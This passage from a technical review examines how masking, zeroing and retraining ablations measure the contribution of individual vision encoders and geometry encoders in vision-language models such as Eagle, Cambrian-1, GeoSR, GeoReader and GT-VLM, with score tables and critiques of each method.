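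Other scores for Eagle-X4 are strong evidence of disruption. The model scores 25.60 on general questions with all four encoders set to zero, but only between 6.5 and 11.0 in the seven combinations that lack EVA-02 and keep at least one other encoder. Missing information alone should not make a model do worse than it does with no visual input, especially in a category made up largely of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns a fair score. Most likely, the partial input stops the model from giving usable answers at all. The 92.8% CUR for EVA-02 comes from one of these seven combinations. Wang and colleagues kept EVA-02 active throughout the test with averages, so it is unknown how much of that figure would remain with a less disruptive replacement.

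Zeroing also makes EVA-02 and ConvNeXt appear able to read only together. On OCR & Chart, Eagle-X4 scores 5.32 with no encoders, 9.14 with EVA-02 alone, 1.97 with ConvNeXt alone and 70.57 with both. The interaction is 70.57 − 9.14 − 1.97 + 5.32, or about +65 points. Nearly all of it would disappear if EVA-02 alone did as well across the category as it does on TextVQA when masked features are replaced with their average instead of zeros.

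In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Eagle-X5 with every possible set of its encoders. The model trained with EVA-02 alone scored 51.99 on OCR & Chart, whereas the finished Eagle-X5 scores 10.68 when all its encoders except EVA-02 are set to zero. So EVA-02 can support a good deal of reading, but this does not prove that it carries the text in the finished model. Eagle's training also updates the encoders, so an EVA-02 trained alone may have learned to read text that ConvNeXt would otherwise have handled.

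Ding and colleagues also report evidence against a simple version of the disruption account. If zeros do harm by shifting the fusion module's input far from normal, answers should change more often on images where the shift is larger. Across 80 comparisons, the correlation between the size of the shift and changed answers averaged 0.03 in absolute value and never exceeded 0.105. But the direction of the shift may matter more than its size, and if zeroing an encoder moves the input by about the same distance for every image, size could not predict which answers change.

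### DeepSeek-VL and the Information Gap

DeepSeek-VL has only SAM and SigLIP, which makes its scores easy to analyse completely. On OCR & Chart it scores 53.96 with both encoders, 27.53 with SAM alone and 27.80 with SigLIP alone. The CURs follow directly:

CUR(SAM) = (53.96 − 27.80) / 53.96 = 48.5%

CUR(SigLIP) = (53.96 − 27.53) / 53.96 = 49.0%

The Information Gap is 0.5%. According to Wang and colleagues, a small gap might mean that all the encoders contribute about equally, though not necessarily much. Here, removing either of the two encoders would halve the score, but the gap would also be zero if neither encoder contributed anything.

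To find out whether the encoders duplicate or complement each other, we need the score with neither of them, b:

interaction = 53.96 − 27.53 − 27.80 + b = b − 1.37

The interaction is positive if the score with both encoders masked is above 1.37 and negative if it is below. Wang and colleagues report a score of 6.77 for DeepSeek-VL, so the interaction is +5.40. SAM's Shapley value is 23.46 points and SigLIP's is 23.73, which sum to the 47.19 points that the two encoders add. The same calculation gives very different interactions in the other categories.

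| Category | Both | SAM alone | SigLIP alone | Neither | Information Gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 69.84 | 60.60 | 61.42 | 31.09 | 1.2% | −21.09 |
| Knowledge | 52.37 | 46.38 | 46.64 | 42.71 | 0.5% | +2.06 |
| OCR & Chart | 53.96 | 27.53 | 27.80 | 6.77 | 0.5% | +5.40 |
| Vision-centric | 61.83 | 55.89 | 57.40 | 46.69 | 2.4% | −4.77 |

The Information Gap is close to zero in every row, while the interaction between the encoders ranges from strong redundancy on general questions to mild synergy on text. On general questions, either encoder alone recovers about three quarters of the gain from using both, compared with less than half on text.

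The synergy on text is too small to rely on, because all these scores come from zeroing. If zeroing one encoder also disturbs the fusion module, and this lowers the score by d points beyond the effect of the lost information, then both single-encoder scores are d points too low. The true interaction is then 5.40 − 2d, so a disturbance of 2.7 points would cancel the synergy. The redundancy on general questions is more reliable, since the same correction would only make it larger.

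Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUR, which measures the effect of removing one encoder at a time, misses such interactions. They also note that their measures don't cover robustness and can't predict a model's performance before training.

### A negative CUR

Cambrian-1 8B scores 56.65 on vision-centric questions with all four encoders and 65.81 with SigLIP masked, which gives SigLIP a CUR of about −16%. Wang and colleagues conclude that SigLIP is actively harmful on these questions, probably because it introduces signals that conflict with those from the other encoders and the fusion module cannot reconcile them. Masking SigLIP also raises the model's overall score by 3.6%, from 63.02 to 65.28. Essentially all of this gain comes from the vision-centric questions, since small gains on general and knowledge questions roughly cancel a loss on text questions.

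If SigLIP's information were harmful in itself, adding it should usually lower the score. The full set of combinations shows otherwise.

| Other active encoders | Without SigLIP | With SigLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 47.38 | +11.55 |
| CLIP | 49.39 | 56.95 | +7.56 |
| DINOv2 | 38.30 | 55.16 | +16.86 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.93 | 63.24 | +7.31 |
| CLIP, DINOv2 | 57.53 | 55.84 | −1.69 |
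| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 55.61 | 57.43 | +1.82 |
| DINOv2, ConvNeXt | 50.31 | 53.47 | +3.16 |
| CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt | 65.81 | 56.65 | −9.16 |

SigLIP helps in six of the eight cases, and its Shapley value is about +3.5 points. It hurts in the other two, both of which have CLIP and DINOv2 active. This could reflect a conflict among the three encoders or a fusion module that combines them badly. The second explanation would be strange, since the module always had all four encoders during training and should work best with the full set.

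The result could also be a scoring artefact. Wang and colleagues also tested Cambrian-1 with 3B and 13B language models. With the same four encoders, these versions scored 64.57 and 65.21, and masking SigLIP lowered their scores by 1.7 points and 1.0 point. The odd figure is therefore the full 8B model's 56.65, which is about eight points below the other two, while its score without SigLIP is about what one would expect. Perhaps the full 8B model often answers in a form that the scoring software marks wrong, and masking SigLIP changes the form of its answers. Reading a hundred of the answers that changed from wrong to right would probably settle this. Until someone does, the evidence that SigLIP harms vision-centric performance is limited to one checkpoint and one scoring set-up.

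It also doesn't contradict *Cambrian-1* (2024), which reported that combining more encoders consistently improved results. That paper compared models built with different sets of encoders, whereas SigLIP's CUR measures the effect of masking SigLIP in a finished model.

### Attention and language-model size

Wang and colleagues looked for the same imbalance inside the models. They recorded how the language model's last layer distributed its attention over the visual tokens, first with all encoders active and then with only one. They compared the two distributions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In Eagle-X5 the divergence was 0.98 with EVA-02 alone and between 2.5 and 3.0 with each of the others alone. In Cambrian-1 8B each of the four encoders alone gave a distribution close to the full model's, with divergences from 0.08 for ConvNeXt to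 0.13 for DINOv2.

The Eagle-X5 result fits EVA-02's large CUR but is weak independent support for it. The single-encoder runs zero out the other encoders, so any effect of the zeros on the fusion module will also appear in the attention. And since each visual token in Eagle combines all the encoders at one position, attention to a token shows which part of the image the model attends to, but not which encoder it relies on. The ranking of encoders also depends on the measure. In Eagle-X4, EVA-02 alone is closest to the full model by KL divergence (0.39), while Pix2Struct alone has infinite divergence because it leaves no attention on some positions that the full model attends to. By ordinary correlation, Pix2Struct is closer than EVA-02, at 0.83 against 0.77.

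Wang and colleagues conclude that redundancy increases as the language model grows. When they masked one encoder in the 13B version of Cambrian-1, the model kept between 70.2% and 98.6% of its score, depending on which encoder they masked. The average Information Gap rose from 22.42% to 27.82% with the larger language model.

Most of that gap comes from ConvNeXt's role in reading text. With ConvNeXt masked, the 3B, 8B and 13B models score nearly the same on OCR & Chart (18.16, 17.53 and 15.72), while the full models score 60.60, 70.08 and 69.99. ConvNeXt's CUR therefore increases from 3B to 8B mainly because the 8B model reads text better before masking, so its score falls further. This increase reflects greater dependence on one encoder rather than redundancy.

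### Training without the encoder

Wang and colleagues also trained three smaller versions of Eagle-X5, following the official training instructions. The table lists their overall scores alongside the masked scores for the same encoders and the scores of the versions that Ding and colleagues trained. Absolute scores from the two studies aren't comparable, since the full model scores about five points lower in Ding and colleagues' study on both general and vision-centric questions.

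| Encoders | Masked, Wang and colleagues | Retrained, Wang and colleagues | Retrained, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 64.93 (none masked) | – | 62.54 |
| All but SAM | 64.69 | 62.06 | 62.22 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | 62.48 | 60.95 | 61.77 |
| EVA-02 | 46.45 | 51.57 | 57.32 |

With only EVA-02 left, the retrained model scores about five points higher than the masked one, as one would expect if the finished model had come to depend on the other encoders. With two or four encoders, though, the retrained models score lower than the masked ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model gains knowledge from training with more encoders and keeps some of it after losing them. This is possible, but they found a gap of 2.87 points between the full model and the version without SAM, while Ding and colleagues, who trained both versions in the same way, found a gap of only 0.32. Differences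 between training runs, or between the recipe Wang and colleagues used for retraining and that of the full model, could easily explain the rest of the gap.

Ding and colleagues tested whether designers can rely on masking. They trained a model with each of the 31 non-empty sets of the five encoders, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and defined two measures. *Capacity* is the score of a model trained with one encoder alone, as a share of the full model's score. *Necessity* is the number of points lost when the model is trained without that encoder, which is its leave-one-out effect with retraining. The next table compares Necessity with the loss from masking, which is calculated from Wang and colleagues' category scores.

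| Encoder removed from Eagle-X5 | Points lost by masking | Points lost after retraining (Necessity) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.980 |
| Pix2Struct | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.840 |
| CLIP | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.869 |
| SAM | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.706 |

Masking and retraining agree to within a few tenths of a point for three of the encoders. For EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, the loss is much smaller after retraining, and their order reverses. A newly trained model can get most of what the finished model loses without EVA-02 from the other four encoders. On text, the loss from removing EVA-02 falls from 8.9 points to 0.3 after retraining.

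Ding and colleagues treat the retrained scores as the ground truth, though they also say that the two methods measure different things. Retraining is clearly the better guide for choosing encoders. Masking could still correctly measure how much the finished Eagle-X5 depends on EVA-02, though the replacement value is the main worry there. Retraining strengthens the case that the encoders are redundant, because a model trained with ConvNeXt alone reaches 98% of the full model's score.

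Each set was trained only once, with one language model and one method of fusion, so small differences between sets mean little. ConvNeXt's first place is well supported, because all 16 models trained with it score at least 61.30 and all 15 trained without it score at most 60.10. Its best partner is less certain. CLIP and ConvNeXt together score 62.28 after training, against 61.77 for EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, and half a point could be chance. But a designer going by the masked scores would conclude that EVA-02 is clearly the better partner, because in the finished Eagle-X5 the pair of CLIP and ConvNeXt scores 51.6, almost 11 points behind EVA-02 and ConvNeXt.

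## Geometry encoders for spatial questions

Some recent vision-language models take their spatial expert from 3D reconstruction. Networks such as VGGT, π³ and Depth Anything 3 use ordinary photographs or video frames to estimate where the camera was for each one and how far away the visible surfaces are. Prismer's depth expert supplies a finished depth map of a single image, whereas a geometry encoder usually supplies internal vectors computed from all the views together, which can encode how one view relates to another. This could help with a question such as "If you stand at the door and face the window, is the sofa on your left?", where the door and the sofa may appear in different frames.

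VGGT outputs three types of token, as *SpatialStack* (2026) describes: a camera token for the viewpoint, several register tokens that hold information about the whole scene, and patch tokens for the geometry of small image regions. In the simplest design, the fusion module adds each patch token to the visual token for the same region:

fused token = visual token + MLP(geometry token)

The MLP is a small network that converts the geometry vector to the right length. The geometry encoder stays frozen while the fusion module and the language model are trained on spatial questions with known answers.

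Scores on spatial benchmarks usually rise after this training, but the training questions alone could be the reason. In *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.0 on VSI-Bench as released and 50.2 after fine-tuning on spatial questions with VGGT features added in this way. The same fine-tuning without any geometry gave 49.8, so only 0.4 of the 17.2 points gained could be due to the geometry, and a difference that small may well be chance.

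Like Prismer's experts, a geometry encoder may supply information that the model already has. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 18 general-purpose models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 84 to 94 on object positions throughout the path from the image embeddings to the answer token, while the models' own answers scored 51. For the direction an object faces, the probes scored 49 to 58 and the answers 15. When asked which of two cubes was above the other, the models were right 90.0% of the time if the physically higher cube was also higher in the picture, and 34.8% of the time if it was not. The probes' accuracy stayed between 81% and 96%.

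The models do use some of this information. When Yang and colleagues edited the visual tokens towards a different above-or-below answer, the models gave that answer about 37 points more often than after a random edit of the same size. But much of what the probes could read had no effect on the answers, and an encoder that supplies positions a second time won't necessarily change that. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) suggests one reason. The models it examined encode colour and shape more strongly than 3D position, and their answers may rely on the stronger signal. A geometry encoder may add more on fine detail, because the probes could barely tell whether two blocks would fit together and the models answered such questions at chance.

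### GeoSR: hiding visual tokens during training

Zhang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuned models ignore geometry because they can fit most of the training answers from appearance. Once they do, the remaining error is small and training has little reason to strengthen the path from the geometry tokens. Their system, GeoSR, blocks the shortcut by setting 80% of the visual tokens to zero in about half of the training examples. The geometry tokens stay in place, so at the hidden positions they are the only source of information about the image. To reduce its error on these examples, the model has to learn to read them. At test time it receives all the visual tokens again. (Zhang and colleagues call this masking, but it is part of training rather than an ablation of a finished model.)

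GeoSR also replaces simple addition with a learned gate:

fused token = α · visual token + (1 − α) · geometry token

The gate α takes a separate value between 0 and 1 for each token and channel, so the model can rely more on geometry in some regions than in others.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of these choices, so the experiment is a retrained ablation. They used VGGT for VSI-Bench, where the scenes are mostly static, and π³ for DSR-Bench, which has 1,484 questions about videos with moving objects and cameras. For DSR-Bench, GeoSR hides visual tokens where the geometry seems most relevant to the question, rather than at random.

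| Benchmark | Visual tokens in training | No geometry | Ordinary fusion | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | All visible | 49.8 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| VSI-Bench | Often hidden | 49.6 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| DSR-Bench | All visible | 64.0 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| DSR-Bench | Often hidden | 58.1 | 64.7 | 66.1 |

The complete GeoSR scores 51.9 on VSI-Bench and 66.1 on DSR-Bench, both 2.1 points above the model without geometry. With ordinary fusion and all tokens visible, the same encoders raise the VSI-Bench score by 0.4 points and lower the DSR-Bench score by 1.2. The experts' apparent value depended on the fusion module in Prismer, and in GeoSR it also depends on the training recipe.

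On DSR-Bench, hiding tokens during training lowers the score of a model without geometry from 64.0 to 58.1. If we compare only models trained with hidden tokens, gated geometry seems to add 8.0 points, but 5.9 of those points make up for that drop, and only 2.1 are an improvement on the best model without geometry. Hiding tokens therefore makes geometry much more necessary but improves accuracy far less. On VSI-Bench, hiding tokens lowers the score of the model without geometry by only 0.2 points, and it brings no benefit without the gate.

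Each score comes from one training run. With 1,484 questions, the standard error of a DSR-Bench score is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the apparent harm from ordinary fusion and GeoSR's advantage over the model without geometry. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 5.9-point loss. The pattern across VSI-Bench tasks gives GeoSR some further support. It beats the model without geometry by 5.5 points on relative direction, 5.2 on route planning and 2.7 on absolute distance, but not on counting objects or estimating their size.

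Even a clear gain would not show what information the model uses from the geometry tokens, since they may also carry information about appearance. A model that often lacks most of its visual tokens could learn to recognise a sofa from VGGT's features, and its score might improve because VGGT acts as a second general-purpose image encoder. To test whether the answers depend on geometry, an experimenter has to change the geometry in the trained model.

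### GeoReader: three sizes for one contribution

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, ran such a test. GeoReader compresses the geometry of each view into one token for the camera's pose (its position and direction) and, in the full version, one for depth. A small network called a Reader produces the tokens. In the first stage of training, the vision-language model is frozen, and the Reader learns to produce tokens from which that model can write a description, for example that the observer moved 0.4 metres to the right and turned left by about 23 degrees. In the second stage, the Reader is frozen and the language model learns to answer spatial questions. Each geometry token then has two parts:

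geometry token = slot embedding + gate · adapter(Reader output)

The slot embedding is a learned vector that marks the token's place and doesn't depend on the image. The gate weights the geometry according to the question.

The test used a version of GeoReader built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with pose tokens only. It covered the 1,050 questions of MindCube-Tiny, which show a scene from several viewpoints and ask how the views fit together. Li and colleagues derived the camera poses from the benchmark's annotations to avoid the errors of estimating them from the images.

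With correct poses, the model scored 89.2. Zeroing the second part of each token lowered the score to 77.2. Shuffling the poses, so that every view received the pose of a different view of the same scene, lowered it to 63.1. A model fine-tuned on the same questions without geometry scored 68.6. The estimated contribution of geometry is therefore 12.0, 26.1 or 20.6 points, depending on which of these three scores is subtracted from 89.2.

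| Comparison with the correct-geometry score | Calculation | Points credited to geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, geometry zeroed | 89.2 − 77.2 | 12.0 |
| Same model, poses shuffled across views | 89.2 − 63.1 | 26.1 |
| Separate model trained without geometry | 89.2 − 68.6 | 20.6 |

The standard error of each score is at most 1.5 points, so the differences between the three values aren't explained by chance in the choice of questions. Comparing against a retrained model again gives a different result from testing the finished model. The finished model's loss also depends on whether the pose information is missing or wrong.

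Shuffling can bring the score below that of a model without geometry because it replaces true information with false information. Li and colleagues recalculated all the relative positions after the shuffle, so the tokens looked normal. Because the poses had been correct throughout training, nothing would have taught the model to check them against the photographs. A model without geometry has to compare the photographs themselves, which is harder but doesn't direct it to the wrong view.

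The same thing happens when estimated poses are wrong. One question asked what was to the right of someone facing the same way as the first camera. The second camera had turned 90 degrees to the right and the third 180 degrees, but Depth Anything 3 estimated 50 and 124 degrees. By those estimates, the third view was the closest to facing right, and GeoReader named the furniture in that view instead of the window in the second.

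It is harder to explain why the model with zeroed geometry scores 8.6 points higher than one that never had any. One possible reason is that the slot embeddings remain after zeroing, so the language model still receives the usual number of tokens in the usual places and may use them for additional computation. Another is that correct poses may have helped the language model learn during training how views relate to each other, and it could keep some of that skill when the poses are removed. A model trained with slot embeddings but no geometry would help separate these explanations. If it scored about 77, the slots would be enough to explain the difference, whereas a score near 69 would suggest that the benefit came from training with poses. Li and colleagues don't report such a model.

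Differences between training runs may also contribute. When Li and colleagues replaced the annotated poses with estimates from Depth Anything 3, for both training and testing, accuracy fell from 89.2 to 81.1 with the 3B model but rose from 85.6 to 93.2 with the 7B model. The annotations are coarse, so the estimates could be more useful in some respects, but that would not explain why accuracy fell with one model and rose with the other. With estimated poses, the 3B model gains 12.5 points over the 3B model without geometry, instead of 20.6.

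The training recipe matters as much here as in GeoSR. With the same annotated poses and the same base model, the retrained contribution ranges from −13.9 to +20.6 points:

- When the Reader learned from question answering alone, the model scored 54.7, well below the 68.6 without geometry.
- With a pretrained, frozen Reader whose output passed through one learned scaling factor, it scored 68.5.
- With the same Reader's output inserted directly, it scored 78.6.
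- With the full adapter and gate, it scored 89.2.

Li and colleagues conclude that geometry helps most when the receiving model can already interpret it, but one of their own comparisons counts against a strong version of this claim. They fused VGGT features with the visual tokens through ordinary cross-attention and trained the model on answers alone. They compare this simpler model's score of 86.1 with GeoReader's 89.2, but GeoReader had annotated poses, while VGGT worked from the images. With estimated poses, GeoReader scores 81.1, five points below the simpler model. Nobody has tested whether the simpler model's answers depend on the geometry in VGGT's features or on other visual information in them.

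The gains are also much smaller outside MindCube. Across six other benchmarks, a GeoReader with estimated poses and depth scored 59.6 on questions about sizes, distances and camera motion, against 56.7 for the same model fine-tuned without geometry. On all other questions the scores were 67.5 and 67.3. This selective gain is good evidence that the geometry itself helps, since there is no obvious reason why extra tokens or computation would improve scores only on the first group.

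### 3DThinker: geometry as a training target

A model can also learn from a geometry encoder without taking its output as input. In *Think with 3D*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, 3DThinker, to produce a short series of internal vectors, or latents, before it writes its reasoning. A projector network converts these latents into VGGT's format, and training pushes the result towards VGGT's features for the same images. After training, the model answers questions without VGGT.

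After this first stage of training, the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 62.7 on MindCube-Tiny, compared with 53.4 after fine-tuning on written reasoning without the latents. Chen and colleagues also converted the latents into point clouds, which roughly showed the scene, and concluded that the latents encode the scene effectively. Together, the higher score and the point clouds suggest that the model forms an image of the room and uses it to answer.

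Li and colleagues tested this with the released first-stage model. In one test, they replaced the latents with zeros. In another, they replaced them with latents the model had produced for a different scene and a question with a different correct option.

| Latents in the released 3DThinker | Correct answers out of 1,050 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 658 | 62.7 |
| Zeros | 660 | 62.9 |
| From another question | 646 | 61.5 |

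Neither change made much difference. If the answers had depended on the scene information in the latents, latents from another scene should have misled the model, as shuffled poses misled GeoReader. Replacing the latents with zeros did not even cause the disruption seen in Eagle-X4. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in the attention patterns on three example questions. Positions that produced the answer gave at most 0.4% of their attention to 3DThinker's latents, compared with 28% to 34% for GeoReader's geometry tokens.

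The 9.3-point gain over written reasoning therefore needs another explanation. Matching VGGT's features changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions, so it could have improved the model even if the latents go unused. Differences in the training recipes could also explain the gain. Chen and colleagues list 52.3 for the same base model fine-tuned on MindCube questions and answers alone, while Li and colleagues reached 68.6 with their own version of that training. Neither model had any geometry, yet their scores differ by 16.3 points, which is more than the gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to their method.

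The point clouds are weaker evidence of geometry in the latents than they look, because the projector also receives the model's image features, which might be enough to produce a rough point cloud by themselves. Running the projector with zeroed latents would test this. Until someone does, we know that 3DThinker was trained to encode geometry in its latents, but not how much geometry they hold.

A second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, raises the score to 75.2. When Chen and colleagues left out the reward for matching VGGT, the score was 68.3, so the reward seems to help, but this does not show that the final model's answers depend on its latents. Chen and colleagues have not released this model, and Li and colleagues could not repeat their test on it.

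### GT-VLM: geometry from the wrong scene

*GT-VLM* (Xun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of comparisons. Its model combines Qwen3.5-4B with VGGT-Omega, a newer version of VGGT, and gives the geometry tokens their own positions in the input instead of adding them to the visual tokens. Each frame has one camera token, sixteen register tokens and a grid of local patch tokens. The model scores 67.42 on VSI-Bench. Qwen3.5-4B scores 53.60 as released and 63.34 after fine-tuning on the same data without geometry, so most of the improvement again comes from the fine-tuning.

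Xun and colleagues kept the images and text the same but replaced the finished model's geometry tokens, either with zeros or with tokens from another scene that had the same number of frames and the same grid size. Unlike zeros, tokens from another scene have the kind of values the model was trained on, but they may mislead the model.

| Tokens replaced | Score with another scene's tokens | Change | Score with zeros | Change |
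|---|---|---|---|---|
| All geometry tokens | 63.52 | −3.90 | 58.54 | −8.88 |
| Local patch tokens | 66.60 | −0.82 | 61.11 | −6.31 |
| Camera and register tokens | 63.28 | −4.14 | 63.29 | −4.13 |

Wrong geometry did more harm than zeros in GeoReader, but it does less in GT-VLM. One reason may be that zeroing was gentler in GeoReader, where the slot embeddings remained, than in GT-VLM, where it erases the tokens completely and there are many more of them. GT-VLM scores 4.8 points lower with zeros than the model trained without geometry, so much of the loss probably comes from disrupting the model. The mismatches also differ, since shuffled poses contradict exactly what MindCube questions test, whereas many VSI-Bench questions don't depend on the camera's position.

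The choice of replacement also reverses the ranking of the two groups of tokens. Replacing the patch tokens with zeros lowers the score by 6.31 points, against 4.13 for the camera and register tokens. When the replacements come from another scene, the camera and register tokens matter far more, and the patch tokens hardly matter. The second ranking is probably the better guide to which scene-specific information the finished model uses. A designer deciding whether to include the camera and register tokens would also need to know how well a model does when trained without them. Xun and colleagues trained a version with only the patch tokens, and it scored 66.90. That is only half a point below the full model, though zeroing the camera and register tokens in the full model lowers its score by about 4 points. EVA-02 in Eagle-X5 also mattered more when removed from the finished model than when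 left out of training.

The results for separate tasks help to distinguish lost information from disruption.

| VSI-Bench task | Correct geometry | Another scene | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction | 79.99 | 70.55 | 64.20 |
| Room size | 69.72 | 63.65 | 63.72 |
| Object counting | 73.19 | 71.19 | 58.02 |
| Object size | 72.63 | 72.75 | 70.93 |

Replacing the geometry tokens with zeros lowers the counting score by 15 points, but replacing them with another scene's tokens lowers it by only 2. Another room's geometry has no reliable information about how many chairs are in this one, so most of the 15-point loss must have a cause other than missing information about the scene. With another scene's geometry, the scores for relative direction and room size fall by 9.4 and 6.1 points, so the model does seem to use the tokens' information about the scene on these tasks. The object size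 score doesn't fall, perhaps because the model can estimate the size of a bed or a table once it has recognised it.

Replacing a scene's geometry with another scene's lowers GT-VLM's score by 3.90 points, very close to the 4.08-point gap between GT-VLM and the model trained without geometry. This may be partly a coincidence. False information should increase the loss from replacement, while any training benefit that survives the replacement would reduce it, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Xun and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence interval for this loss, from 2.69 to 5.08 points, covers variation between scenes but not between training runs.

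### Geometry written out as text

*Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* avoids most of these problems because its system involves no additional training. One network outlines the objects in a video, and Depth Anything 3 estimates depth and camera positions. An ordinary program then counts the objects and calculates their sizes, the distances between them, the order in which they appear and the area of the room. It writes the results into the prompt as structured text called the spatial code, with entries such as "1.18 meters". Four small models answered the VSI-Bench questions from video frames alone, from the code alone, and from both. The scores below are averages over the four models, and the single-task averages were calculated from the published results.

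| Questions | Frames only | Code only | Frames and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.1 | 53.3 | 57.1 |
| Absolute distance | 38.6 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Room size | 55.1 | 65.1 | 61.9 |
| Relative direction | 48.2 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Appearance order | 54.6 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| Object counting | 64.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

Overall, adding the code to the frames raises the score by about 4 points. If b is the score with neither input, the interaction between them is 57.1 − 53.1 − 53.3 + b, or b − 49.3. A model given neither input is unlikely to score as high as 49.3, so the two inputs overlap a good deal. The code's effect also varies widely by task. It raises the absolute distance score by 27 points and lowers the counting score by 20.

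On absolute distance, all four models score between 65.4 and 67.3 with the code alone, because the program has already calculated the distance and the model only has to find the number and repeat it. According to the study, such scores mainly reflect the quality of the program. The expert supplies the result of the spatial reasoning as well as the information it needs, so credit for the calculation belongs to the program. Relative direction leaves more for the language model to do, so the scores vary more. With the code alone, the two larger models score 63.4 and 64.7, and the two smaller ones score 39.7 and 44.9.

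Counting gives some of the clearest evidence that the models use the code, even though using the code lowers their scores. The program can't count an object that the first network failed to outline, and all four models score 41.4 when they answer from the code alone. From the frames alone, they score between 58.1 and 70.3. With both inputs, three of the four score between 40.4 and 44.1, close to the score for the code alone.

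## Replacing an encoder or the language model

When a vision-language model has only one encoder, masking it removes the image altogether, so the loss reveals little about that particular encoder. Developers more often swap encoders, and compare the scores that encoders A and B reach within one recipe R:

v(A, R) − v(B, R)

The recipe includes the connection to the language model, the training data, the learning rates and the compute budget. The difference therefore depends on how well each encoder fits the recipe as well as on what it extracts from the image. If the developers tuned the recipe using encoder A, encoder B may score lower only because it needs a higher learning rate.

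Encoder choice was a main theme of several design studies in 2024. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that MouSi and Eagle favoured combining several encoders with complementary strengths. Cambrian-1 ranked encoders trained with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, above DINOv2. Tests of the encoders by themselves had given the opposite order.

An encoder's quality on its own only moderately predicts how well it will do in a swap. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired 70 encoders with three small language models and trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe. They also tested each encoder alone by training a linear classifier on its output. The rank correlation between scores on this test and the assembled models' average scores on 11 benchmarks was 0.48, 0.57 and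 0.59 for the three language models.

RAVEL, the paper's own measure, checks whether images that are close together in the encoder's output have captions that are close together in the language model's. Its correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 don't establish that the fit between encoder and language model explains most of the remaining variation. An older measure based on the same comparison reached only 0.36 to 0.47, and much of RAVEL's advantage comes from rescaling the vectors so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. The correlations therefore don't separate an encoder's fit with a particular language model from its general quality.

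Replacing the language model has also given mixed results. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which a better language model did not necessarily make a better vision-language model, and another that found the language model to be more of a bottleneck than the encoder.

### Does the encoder need pretraining?

Most encoder swaps compare two pretrained encoders, so they can't show whether the pretraining was necessary. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) separated three things a pretrained encoder brings to a model: what it learned in pretraining, parameters that process only image data, and a position ahead of the language model, where it processes the image without any text.

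They trained every part of every model themselves on common data, including the language models, which had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters in the main tests. The encoder had 0.4 billion. They matched the designs on lifetime compute, which covers every training stage before the final instruction tuning:

lifetime compute = encoder pretraining + text-only training + multimodal training

A design that uses compute to pretrain its encoder has less left for training the whole model. Earlier comparisons usually counted only the compute for the multimodal stage and left out the encoder's pretraining.

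Brown and colleagues pretrained encoders for the 1.7B language model with four objectives. When pretraining took 7.4% or 15% of the compute budget, all four did about as well as an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model. At 60%, they did clearly worse. Pretraining did not help even when its compute was not counted toward the budget. Using about six times as much compute for pretraining raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 80.4% to 84.4%. But the assembled model scored highest with the least pretrained of these encoders, and an encoder with no pretraining matched that score.

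The outcome of this swap depended on the training recipe. When Brown and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained on text, the pretrained encoder no longer matched the one trained from scratch. It did worse mostly on charts, text in images and visual detail.

They also removed the encoder and retrained the model. The table gives scores for the 1.7B language model, averaged within each of four benchmark categories.

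| Design | All | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 57.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 46.5 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 45.0 |
| No encoder, 0.4B more parameters in the language model | 38.8 | 51.6 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| 0.4B for image tokens only, first eight layers | 45.0 | 57.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| 0.4B for image tokens only, last eight layers | 35.1 | 42.6 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
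| 0.4B in a separate branch for all tokens, first eight layers | 42.3 | 54.1 | 37.4 | 30.8 | 46.7 |

Leaving out the encoder lowers the score by 5.4 points overall and by 13.0 on text and charts. The model without an encoder still receives the image, because a linear layer passes small patches of it directly to the language model, which learns to do the visual processing itself. The drop is therefore a leave-one-out effect with retraining, and is probably much smaller than the drop from removing the image would be.

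Extra parameters that process only image tokens make up the difference if they are in the early layers. Enlarging the language model by the same number of parameters does not. The better reading of text in these models therefore comes mostly from early processing capacity reserved for the image, and requires neither pretraining nor a separate encoder. An exception is a patch-processing network with only 0.04 billion parameters, which did poorly on ordinary images but matched the encoder when it compressed much larger images into the same number of tokens.

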